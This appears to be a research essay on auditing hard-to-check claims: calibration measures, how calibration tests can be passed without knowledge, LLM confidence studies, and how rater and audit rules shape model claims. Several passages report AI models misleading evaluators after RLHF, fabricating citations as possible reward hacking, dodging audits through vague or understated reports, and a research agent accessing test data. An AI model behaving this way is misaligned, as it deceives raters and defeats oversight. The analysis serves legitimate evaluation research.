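The choice of questions can also hint at the answers. If researchers write questions about 2025 from that year's news, they are less likely to ask about the results of a company that closed in 2024, because it was in the news less. A model could infer from the question that the company survived. If a 2026 test includes a question about whether something will happen by 2040, and the answer is already known, that answer must be yes. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the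 time of the test.

Metaculus's staff, quoted in *AI forecasting in 2026*, distrust claims that AI systems equal superforecasters when the evidence comes from backtests.

### Distant dates and unmet conditions

Scoring a long-term forecast can take decades, but the same people can be scored on nearer questions. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about long-term dangers such as nuclear war and AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. This gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts, and skill over three years may not carry over to fifty. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but all the forecasters were human.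 The ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to predict them, which would require closing every leak described above.

A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met. Suppose the journalist gives the ferry an 80% chance of running in 2035 if the council renews its subsidy. If the council refuses, there is no outcome to score the forecast against, and a prediction market would refund the bets. Her forecasts can still be checked for consistency, because the probability she gives to the council renewing the subsidy and the ferry running in 2035 must be 80% of the probability she gives to renewal alone.

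Even if the council renews the subsidy and the ferry survives, the subsidy may not have saved it. The council might renew the subsidy only because passengers had returned, in which case the ferry might have survived without it. A conditional forecast can therefore be correct without showing what the council's decision would cause.

According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now studying both conditional and causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to see what the decision caused. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the blog suggests that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in both.

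## What can a track record say about a claim nobody can check?

An inventor pays a search firm to find out whether anyone has already patented her design. The firm says it is 95% sure that nobody has. She can't repeat the search and may never learn whether the answer was right. But if she knows that only 85% of the firm's earlier answers given with 95% confidence were true, she should be about 85% sure of this one, unless something sets it apart from the others.

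A reader who relies on a track record is asking how often claims of this kind, at this stated confidence, are true, rather than whether this particular claim is true. The evidence comes from other claims that somebody could check.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove true at that confidence. Suppose independent experts have checked 400 of the firm's answers. To measure calibration, they sort the answers into bins of similar stated confidence and count the true ones in each.

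| Average stated confidence | Answers | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 3 points |
| 75% | 100 | 66 | 66% | 9 points |
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the first column against the fourth. A perfectly calibrated source would have every point on the diagonal. This firm's points all lie below the diagonal, so the firm is overconfident.

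Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

For the firm, this is 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.5 × 10, or 8 percentage points, which researchers would write as 0.08.

Human experts can do far worse. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' predictions between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad ones that happened 12% of the time.

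### How many checked claims it takes

A gap as large as Tetlock's shows up quickly, but small gaps at high confidence are expensive to detect. Suppose that a source says 95% and is right 90% of the time. An auditor wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest source, and an 80% chance of catching this one. The usual formula for the number of claims to check is

n = [1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)]² / 0.05²

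which gives about 150. In practice, the auditor would reject the 95% figure if 13 or more of the 150 claims were false. That would happen 4% of the time at a true rate of 95%, and 75% of the time at a true rate of 90%. (The 75% falls short of 80% because errors come in whole numbers.)

It would take about 800 claims to distinguish an actual accuracy of 98% from a stated 99%, but only about 30 to distinguish 60% from a stated 80%. These figures are for a single bin.

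Published tests often have few forecasts at a given confidence level. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models to forecast the outcomes of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 events a probability above 90%, with an average of 94.6%, and 14 of them (70%) happened. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 46% to 88%, which is low enough to show that the model was overconfident but too wide to show by how much.

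### Calibrated and useless

If 60% of a source's claims are true, the source can state 60% confidence in every claim and have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Its figures then don't help a reader decide which claims to trust. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn of this.

An informed source can hide what it knows in a similar way. Suppose the search firm knows that half of its answers are 95% likely to be true and the other half only 65%. If it says 80% about all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its customers can't tell the doubtful answers from the sound ones. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that, over the long run, a calibration test lets an expert merge forecasts towards their average but not make them more extreme than her real beliefs.

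A checker therefore also needs to know how well a source's confidence separates true claims from false ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. A source that always says 60% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The two qualities can conflict. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, imagines two experts who each forecast rain for 1,000 days, giving a 5% chance for a hundred days, 15% for another hundred, and so on up to 95%. For the first expert, it rains on 5% of the "5%" days, 15% of the "15%" days, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than a 50% chance and always rains on the rest. The second expert is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, and anyone who knew the pattern could predict the weather perfectly.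 For this reason, Cooke objects to adding up such scores. Someone who takes each probability at face value, for example to price insurance, is better off with the calibrated expert.

ECE is also a poor basis for ranking models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that differences in accuracy confound comparisons of ECE. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* finds that models with similar ECE can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers with near certainty.

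### Good averages, bad groups

Suppose the firm gives 90% confidence to 1,000 claims and 900 are true, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy. Of the 1,000 claims, 800 are about what a particular patent covers, and 95% of those are true. The other 200 are claims that no earlier patent exists, and only 70% of those are true. The inventor has asked for an absence claim, so the firm's overall record is misleading for her.

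Multicalibration requires a source to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. The groups may overlap, so the same claim can belong to groups for absence claims, chemistry claims and claims from long reports. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and lets the collection include any group that a given family of simple rules can pick out. The paper focuses on predictions about people, where a good average can hide bad predictions for a minority.

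The requirement applies only to groups that somebody has specified, and checking it takes many more claims. Four types of claim take about 600 checked claims at one confidence level and about 1,800 at three. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes a weaker standard, multiaccuracy, which requires only that average confidence match the share of true claims in each group, so an auditor can pool the confidence levels. The search firm would fail even this standard, because its average confidence on absence claims was 90% and only 70% of them were true.

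### Passing the test without knowing anything

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test, whatever the weather does. She only has to choose some of her forecasts at random and see each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Their later account gives a short proof:

1. The forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. She plays a game against Nature, which picks the weather, and her loss is her calibration score, a squared version of the gap in ECE.
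2. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest permitted figure. Over enough days, her expected loss would be at most about 1/k.
3. The minimax theorem covers games like this, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It states that if she can keep her loss this low against every announced strategy, she has a single randomised strategy that keeps it this low with no announcement.

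Randomising matters because Nature could defeat a predictable forecaster by sending rain whenever she says less than 50% and sunshine whenever she says more.

In 2003 Sandroni extended the result to other tests. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows the test but not the probabilities can pass it just as often. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can treat the secret test as a random choice among known tests.

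Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys the large literature that followed. Foster and Vohra describe several ways around the result:

- Compare forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test checks each forecaster separately on the days when a rival made a particular forecast. If it rains every other day, someone who always says 50% is calibrated. But if a rival correctly says 100% on the wet days, the 50% forecasts fail on exactly those days.
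- Make faking too hard to compute. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers.
- Assume something about the world. If the weather follows patterns that a forecaster can learn, a test can require her to name a date by which she will have learned them.

Comparing forecasters also has a limit. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of them knows the truth, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts, without coordinating.

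An audit of written claims can avoid the original problem more simply by collecting every stated confidence before anyone checks a claim. The ignorant forecaster then gets no feedback, and no strategy can keep her calibrated both when all the claims are true and when all are false. She can still pass if she knows the base rate, so the audit should also report AUROC.

### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

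Every use of a track record assumes that performance on claims that could be checked carries over to the claim in question. Cooke's "classical model" relies on this assumption openly. Risk analysts use it when they need expert estimates of quantities that nobody will observe in time. They first ask the experts "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know, and then give more weight to the experts who did well.

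Cooke reports a test of this on 62 studies. Other researchers set the weights using some of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the 62 (73%). This is good evidence that skill carries over from one checkable question to another in the same field, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to the quantities of interest, because researchers later observed those in only a few studies.

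Short records also mislead. Cooke considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. This expert has a 24% chance of looking better calibrated on five seed questions than an expert whose ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. The chance is 14% on ten questions.

Claims that resolve by themselves are seldom typical of the rest. People check what is easy to check, and a record of easy claims can make a source look more reliable than it is. According to the news site ActuIA, a 2026 preprint found that GPT-4o and other OpenAI models were most overconfident on the hardest questions. Absence claims have the opposite problem, because only the false ones resolve by themselves, when somebody comes across a counterexample. A record of these cases would contain only failures, so it can't show how often the source is right.

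A correction for overconfidence can fail outside the setting in which it was fitted. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that corrections fitted on easy mathematics problems helped on harder versions, but those fitted on the harder versions generally made calibration worse on the easy ones. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026), a Mistral model three steps into a search was 93% confident in its most confident answers, but 79% of them were right. A correction fitted at the start of the search lowered its confidence to 56%, so the model went from 14 points overconfident to 23 points underconfident.

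A new version of a model needs its own track record. Scale AI compared four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The older model o1 was 93% confident on average and right 8% of the time, while o3 was 55% confident and right 20% of the time. Both were overconfident, but a user who had learned how far to adjust o1's confidence figures would have needed a different adjustment for o3.

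Many claims are made without a probability. "There appears to be no earlier patent" can't count against the firm's record even if an earlier patent turns up. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses survey results on what people understand by 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite", and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has three language models rate how confident each phrase sounds. Either method turns old hedges into approximate probabilities, but these reflect what a typical reader would infer, which may not be what the writer believed. It is safer to ask the source for a probability when it makes the claim.

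### An audit of claims that are expensive to check

Between claims that anyone can check and claims that nobody can, there are many that an expert could settle in a few days. An audit of those comes closer to the uncheckable ones than a quiz with known answers does. It could run as follows:

1. The auditor defines the population, such as every claim that one version of a system made for customers in March, and sorts it by type: absence, aggregate, statistical, forecast and plain fact.
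2. The system states a probability for every claim before anyone decides which ones to check.
3. The auditor draws claims at random within each type.
4. Experts who can't see the stated probabilities investigate each claim as thoroughly as the budget allows. They may answer "cannot be determined", and the auditor reports how often they do.
5. The auditor publishes the share of true claims for each type and confidence level, with confidence intervals.

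Forecasts can be checked and added to the results once their dates pass. If an expert needs two days to check an absence claim, checking 150 of them takes 300 working days, so most organisations could test only a few confidence levels.

Step 2 needs clear wording. Nel asked models for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions. But "yes" was right only 40% of the time and the model was 65% accurate, so it must often have answered "no". It had probably stated its confidence in its own answer. On that reading, its average confidence was 80%, which is 15 points above its accuracy. The published expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395 suggests a gap of almost 40 points.

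The experts' mistakes in step 4 also distort the result. If they wrongly reject one true claim in twenty, a source that is right 95% of the time will seem to be right about 90% of the time, which is the same difference that 150 checks can detect. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare biographical claims with Wikipedia. It marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those judgments after reading them.

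When experts check claims that something is absent, they are more likely to accept a false claim than to reject a true one, because they may miss the counterexample. If 20% of a source's claims are false and the experts catch 80% of those, they will refute only 16% of the claims, and the source will appear to be right 84% of the time instead of 80%. Planting known counterexamples, like planting flaws in a code review, can measure how often the experts miss them, and the source's track record can then be corrected.

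In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) used part of this design to check an automatic grader. He fixed the sampling plan in advance and, as the only reviewer, checked 84 answers without seeing which model wrote them or how the grader had marked them. He confirmed all 25 sampled answers that the grader had passed, but notes that up to about 13% of its passes could still be wrong.

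From the published result, the inventor would learn that, for example, 78% of the absence claims this system made at 95% confidence survived an expert search, but not whether hers is among them. If the system's record gets steadily worse as claims get harder to check, she should expect it to be worse still on claims that nobody can check.

### Measurements of language models in 2025 and 2026

Sánchez's main experiment tested six models on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, with three attempts at each question. The models received only the documents they needed in one condition, and those documents mixed with many irrelevant ones in the other. The table shows the answers that two of the models gave with at least 90% confidence.

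| Model and documents | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, needed documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all documents | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, needed documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, all documents | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in every answer in the first row, so its confidence barely indicated which answers were wrong. The grader had rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A more lenient matching program changed 46 verdicts across the six models, all from wrong to right, so the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller.

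Other studies also found large differences between models. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports 24,000 trials on four models. Kimi K2 was overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.726 and only 23.3% of its answers correct. By contrast, *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 was too cautious in its forecasts.

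A model's calibration also depends on how it is asked for its confidence. Meyer and colleagues gave 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. When the models stated their confidence along with the answer, ECE was 0.05 and 0.03, and AUROC was 0.94 and 0.96. When the researchers instead asked DeepSeek afterwards how likely its answers were to be true, it said 78% on average, although 91% were right. Rewording that later question moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the two models' answers. Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, improved calibration by up to 26% by presenting a model's answer to it as if the user had written it.

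Evidence on long answers is thinner. In the biography test, DeepSeek gave a confidence for each of 100 claims about 20 people. After the corrections, 83 were supported, five contradicted and 12 undetermined. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted claims. The difference is in the right direction, but five contradicted claims are too few to measure calibration. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) used tasks in which software could mark each part of a long answer. ECE rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of the answer to more than 0.5 near the end. The study took confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, so a model that states its confidence might behave differently.

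None of these studies reports calibration separately for absence or aggregate claims. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) comes closest for aggregates. It examines research reports that present mixed or conditional evidence as decisive even though each claim has support. A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" can't capture this, so the paper grades how far a claim departs from the evidence. For absences, Zyskind's models gave a probability with each verdict on whether anyone had studied a research question, so such answers could be scored for calibration.

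*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) calls calibration "largely infeasible" for open-ended reports because they have no definitive reference answers. But experts could supply such answers for a few hundred randomly chosen claims.

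## How should raters and training schemes treat these claims?

Experts can investigate a few hundred claims for an audit, but training an AI model takes far more judgements, most of them quick. Training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common, so how raters treat hard-to-check claims affects which claims the model later makes.

### What the rating rule rewards

Suppose a model has searched thoroughly and found no test of a drug in infants. If raters accept only claims supported by an attached quotation, as GopherCite's raters did, the model gets no reward for the true statement "nobody has tested this drug in infants". It does better by leaving the statement out, or by quoting a paper that calls the data on infants "limited", which proves little. If raters instead reward whatever sounds plausible, the model gets the same reward for the statement after one search as after fifty, so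 it learns to overclaim.

The training reward in *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on an AI research agent, shows how the quotation problem could arise. For one part of the reward, a judge model gives each cited claim one point, half a point or zero, depending on how well the cited text supports it. An uncited claim gets one point if the judge thinks it needs no citation, and zero otherwise. An honest but uncited absence claim would often score zero, while the same claim with a loosely related source might get half a point. This is an inference from the scoring rule, not an experimental result, and other parts of the reward might offset it.

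Ordinary users seem to reward citations whether or not they support the claim. In *Search Arena* (2025), which analyses users' choices between AI answers, irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal (coefficient of 0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Researchers comparing answers to scientific questions in *SciArena* (2025), by contrast, clearly preferred relevant, correctly placed citations.

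*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. Researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an answer when its relative number of citations rose by one standard deviation, and 1.8 points more likely when the variety of its sources did. Four AI judges put more weight on variety, although they couldn't open the sources. These are correlations, since nobody changed the citations while keeping the rest of the answer the same.

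In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested how pressure to cite affects language models. He put 900 questions, a third of which had no correct citation, to twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34% to 74% in models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the raw models it fell from 9% to 1%, partly because they seldom cite anything. Asking for a long answer had a smaller effect. Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that this is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while failing the measure's purpose. He changed the prompt, not the reward, and the models may simply have been following instructions.

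*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. After this training, human evaluators' error rate rose from 43% to 59% on one set of questions and from 31% to 46% on programming tasks. The training made answers more convincing but not reliably more correct. A less flawed reward produced models that misled people far less often.

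None of these experiments trained one copy of a model under a quotation-only rule and another under a different rule, then counted the true absence claims each left out. The idea that a quotation-only rule suppresses such claims is therefore still a prediction based on incentives.

### Raters with time to search

Giving raters more time may not help much. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" (the actual figure was 75%).

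After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The chance to earn $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. They answered correctly about 74% of the time, so they would have done as well by copying GPT-4. Ten other people, who never saw an AI answer, averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 participants.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. This may be especially likely with absence claims, because every search that finds nothing looks like confirmation.

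An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who could question a model did better than the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if they had sent the model more than one message. They suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted what the model said. The pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The strategy works only while raters know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

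In another experiment, with 192 people, those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were no more accurate overall, but they did better when the model was wrong. This suggests showing raters the case both for and against a claim. Having raters search before they see the model's conclusion may also help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution in the published version of *Confirmation Bias* that their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested.

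Training can also steer a model towards the claims that raters get wrong. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a form of debate that tolerates human errors on a small share of questions, even when nobody knows which ones. One debater may overwrite the human's answers on up to that share of questions, and an argument wins only if it still holds after those changes. It is hard to decide which set of questions the share should be measured on, because people who are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the questions that trained debaters choose to ask. Developers should therefore measure raters' errors again after training, on claims from the new model.

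### What review of an answer can't find

Even a perfect reader can't find what an answer omits by reading the answer. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) makes this argument about New York's court rules on AI, which rely on filers to review their documents carefully. A lawyer can look up a cited case and discover that it doesn't exist, but if the document leaves out a binding decision, "nothing in the output points to what is absent". Williams concludes that finding such an omission requires redoing the work.

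He is right that reading the output isn't enough, but some checks take less work than redoing everything. Someone with the sources can read a random sample of them, as with the clinic's transcripts, and the search log may show that nobody looked for appeal decisions.

Williams also argues that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document, because it isn't a sample from a closed collection like those in legal document review. But experts could use these methods to assess a tool's output as a whole, by redoing the research for a random sample of its documents and reporting how many omitted a binding case.

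### Options for a claim that a rater can't confirm

A rater can mark a claim "unverifiable" instead of false, so that a weak check doesn't count against a true claim. In Naboulsi's study, an automatic search of databases agreed with hand-checked labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish an invented citation from one that the databases didn't cover. He therefore recorded court cases as unverifiable when the database had no match for them.

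But the label also lets a model avoid the penalty for false claims. If raters leave unverifiable claims out of the score, a model with six confirmed claims and two false ones scores 75%. It could score 100% by wording the two false claims too vaguely to check. Awarding half a point for unverifiable claims doesn't solve this, because the model would still gain by being vague whenever its confidence in a claim was below 50%. It is better to queue the claims that get this label and have experts check a random sample.

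Narrowing a claim of absence to what the model searched makes it checkable, because a rater can repeat the search behind "we found no trial in these two registers on 1 September". But a model could learn to make safe but useless claims, such as "the first page of results showed no trial", so raters should also score how good the search was, for example by counting how many known trials of similar drugs the same method finds.

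Splitting a claim into parts works well for many aggregate claims. For example, "Most of these 40 studies found a benefit" becomes a count and 40 statements about single studies, each with a passage to quote. Splitting works less well when a conclusion needs every part to be true, because small doubts about each part add up, as they do in debate. Checking the parts also can't reveal that a 41st study is missing.

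Scoring the search record lets raters reward careful work even when they can't confirm the result. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. The researchers planted errors in the system's work and asked people to find them. Some reviewers had only the paper and the code, while others could question an AI "audit agent" with access to the full record. The share of reported problems that matched a planted error was nine times as high in the second group. The experiment doesn't show how much the record would help someone without the AI. The audit agents also found a real fault: the system had gained access to test data while developing a model.

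If raters reward long search logs, a model may learn to run pointless searches. Raters should instead give credit for finding known items, not for the number of queries. Software should write the log so that the model can't invent entries, though the log will still omit any search that nobody thought of.

### How large must the penalty be?

Random expert checks cost the most per claim, but if exposure brings a penalty, they can also discourage false claims that nobody checks. Suppose a false claim gains g when it passes. An auditor checks each claim with probability q, and a check exposes a false claim with probability d. An exposed claim gains nothing and incurs a penalty L. On average, a false claim earns

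(1 − qd)g − qdL

which is zero or less when

L ≥ g(1 − qd)/(qd)

If auditors check 5% of claims and expose 60% of the false ones they check, qd is 0.03. The penalty must then be at least 0.97/0.03 times the gain, or about 32 times. The table gives the minimum penalty, as a multiple of the gain, for other audits.

| Share of claims audited | Audit exposes 20% of false claims | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
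| 5% | 99 | 32 | 21 |
| 20% | 24 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

For an absence claim, d is the sensitivity of the auditor's own search, so it is probably lower than for a misquotation. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lets the auditor set a different audit rate for each kind of report. If an audit exposes 60% of misquotations but only 20% of false absence claims, auditors would have to check absence claims three times as often to keep the expected penalty the same.

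The formula assumes that the alternative to a false claim earns nothing. If the model earned half the gain g for saying "I could not establish this", the minimum penalty would fall from 32 to about 16 times g. Rewarding honest uncertainty can therefore partly replace punishment, but too large a reward would encourage the model to give up early.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) adds the cost of preparing a report. If honest work costs more than faking it by half of g, the minimum penalty rises to 49 times the gain. (The paper's final inequality has the two costs the wrong way round, but this result follows from its payoff formulas.)

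The formula also deters only claims to which the model assigns no chance of being true. At the minimum penalty, a false claim has an average reward of zero, so a guess with any chance of being true still has a positive average reward. To make the average reward negative when the model's confidence is below 80%, we have to replace qd with 0.2 × qd, which raises the penalty to about 166 times the gain.

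Such penalties may be hard to use in training. With q at 5% and d at 60%, only about 30 of every 1,000 false claims would be penalised, and the rest would still earn the reward. If the model makes few claims of some type, training may include no penalised examples of that type. A method that caps large penalties would also break the condition.

### Which claims to audit

The auditor has to set the audit rate in advance and stick to it. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), a mathematical study of how governments can obtain honest reports, explains that once a regulator expects everyone to tell the truth, it has no reason to keep paying for checks, and then lying becomes profitable again. The result also requires fines that the regulator can collect. An AI developer could build the audit rate into its training software but might still cut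 the audit budget after a run of clean audits.

If a model's own report determines which claims look important, the model can exploit audits that concentrate on those claims. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that report how much each factor influenced an answer. If auditors mainly check the factors a model calls influential, it can avoid scrutiny by understating them all. Assigning 10% of the audit budget to checks chosen without regard to the report made honesty more advantageous than complete suppression in almost all the cases tested. The comparison doesn't cover a model that hides only one factor. Similarly, if auditors checked only confident claims, a model could avoid scrutiny by hedging, so auditors should choose some checks without regard to wording.

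### When the auditor is wrong

A large penalty also magnifies the effect of the auditor's own mistakes. With the penalty of 166 times the gain, suppose auditors wrongly reject 10% of the true claims they check. If they audit 5% of claims, a true claim has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly punished. This reduces its average gain by 0.83g, to 0.17g. The model's confidence must then be 96%, rather than 80%, before making a claim has a positive expected gain. If auditors wrongly rejected 12% of the true claims they checked, the model would do best to make no claim even at 100% confidence.

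The rule would then suppress true absence claims, as the quotation rule might. Meyer and colleagues overturned many of the AI judge's findings in their biography test, so wrongful rejections at these rates are plausible.

One safeguard is to punish an absence claim only when the auditor produces a counterexample that meets the stated inclusion rule. Auditors will miss some false claims, which lowers d, but they will rarely punish a true one. Claimants should also be able to appeal, because experts often disagree about what counts as relevant. Checking more claims with a smaller penalty is safer still, if the developer can afford the extra checks. Forecasts don't need such a penalty, because a proper scoring rule already rewards honesty.

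### Seventeen audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits of whether people at AI companies understand the work that AI does for them. An auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. They would get little notice, so that they couldn't learn the material just for the meeting. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the problem was fixed. They could appeal, and a failure shouldn't affect their performance reviews.

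Under the proposal, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure if 25% of the work would fail, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is 0.992. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. At the 25% rate, an auditor who recognised only 60% of failures would need 29 audits to have a 99% chance of catching at least one.

The audits are designed to reveal a widespread loss of understanding, and even after 17 passes the failure rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose some work that looks risky, but those audits can't count towards the 17. Nobody has yet shown that such audits improve understanding. Raters could use the same method for absence claims by asking the researchers why they left out a database or chose a search term. Good answers would show that the researchers understood the search, but not that it found everything.

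### What to ask of each type of claim

The last column of the table gives examples of how confident a rater may be when the claimant has met the demands and the checks are sound.

| Type of claim | What to demand from the claimant | What to sample | What would refute it | How confident a rater may be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Domain, date, search terms, inclusion rule and search log | Items the search left out, or known items if there is no list | One item that meets the inclusion rule | 83% after an empty search with 80% sensitivity, if the claim was 50% likely beforehand |
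| Aggregate | A full list of sources, where it came from and how the claimant counted them | Sources on the list, including those the summary never quotes | A random sample clearly at odds with the claim, or an omission that changes the conclusion | 95% that a share is within about 14 points of the result from 50 random sources |
| Statistical | Population, sampling frame, response rate, data and code | New random cases, and people who did not respond | An impossible number, or a new random sample clearly at odds with the claim | 95% that a fault rate is below 1% after 300 clean random checks |
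| Forecast | Probability, date and a rule for deciding the outcome | Earlier forecasts of the same kind at similar confidence | The outcome, if the forecast was 0% or 100% | About 70% if 70% of those earlier forecasts came true |
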